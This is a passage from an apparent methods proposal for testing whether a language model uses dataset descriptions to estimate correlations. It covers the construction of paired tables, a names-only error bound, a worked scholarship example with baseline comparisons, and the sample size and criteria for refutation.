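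2. **Form the pairs.** Match each table with a second one that covers a different population, measures a variable differently, or contains only rows that meet a realistic selection rule. Continue until there are 100 pairs in which the correlation reverses, 100 in which it changes by at least 0.3 but keeps its sign, and 100 in which it stays the same.
3. **Write the descriptions.** Have someone who hasn't seen the correlations describe in two or three factual sentences who or what is in each table and how the variables were measured. If a program that only looks for words such as "more" and "less" can guess the signs, rewrite the descriptions.
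4. **Question the model.** Ask for each correlation in a new conversation, without any hint that it may be unusual. Give the model the names alone, the names with the correct description, the names with the description of the other table in the pair, and neutral labels with the correct description.

The reference values are the correlations in the actual rows, so both sign and size have a correct answer. For a pair of tables with correlations $r_A$ and $r_B$, let $\hat r_A$ and $\hat r_B$ be the model's estimates. The error for the pair is

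$$E = \frac{|\hat r_A - r_A| + |\hat r_B - r_B|}{2}.$$

A model that sees only the names has to give the same estimate $m$ for both tables, apart from random variation in its answers. Its error then has a lower limit, however good its memory is:

$$\frac{|m - r_A| + |m - r_B|}{2} \;\ge\; \frac{|r_A - r_B|}{2}.$$

For all scholarship candidates and the winners with the highest totals, the limit is (0.50 + 0.33) / 2, or about 0.42. A model with a lower average error must be getting information from the descriptions.

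The scholarship example shows why the test also needs pairs that don't reverse. Suppose three models all estimate 0.6 for the full set of candidates. The table shows their estimates for three groups of winners, with the error in brackets.

| How the scholarship chooses winners | Correct value | Uses only the names | Always changes the sign | Uses the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By lottery | 0.50 | 0.6 (0.10) | −0.6 (1.10) | 0.6 (0.10) |
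| By maths mark | 0.23 | 0.6 (0.37) | −0.6 (0.83) | 0.4 (0.17) |
| By total | −0.33 | 0.6 (0.93) | −0.6 (0.27) | −0.1 (0.23) |
| **Average error** | | **0.47** | **0.73** | **0.17** |

Two more baselines would help. One is the correlation between the same two columns in older published tables, which shows how accurate the model could be from good memory of similar data alone. The other is the correlation in ten random rows of the table itself. If the model's estimates are no more accurate than those from ten rows, an analyst who has the data gains little from asking it.

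With 200 pairs whose correlations differ, and errors with a standard deviation of 0.25, the margin of error on the average would be about 0.035, small enough to detect a modest benefit from the descriptions.

The results would support the strongest conclusion if they met three conditions. With correct descriptions, the model's average error on the 200 pairs whose correlations differ must be clearly below both the names-only limit and the error of the older tables. That error must rise when the model gets the other table's description instead. On the 100 pairs whose correlations are equal, the model's two estimates with correct descriptions must stay close together. An error between the names-only limit and the model's own names-only score would be weaker evidence, because the descriptions would help but an ideal guess from the names would still be better.

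If the correct descriptions didn't lower the error at all compared with the names alone, that would refute the claim for this kind of data, even if the same model got the sign right in every invented world.
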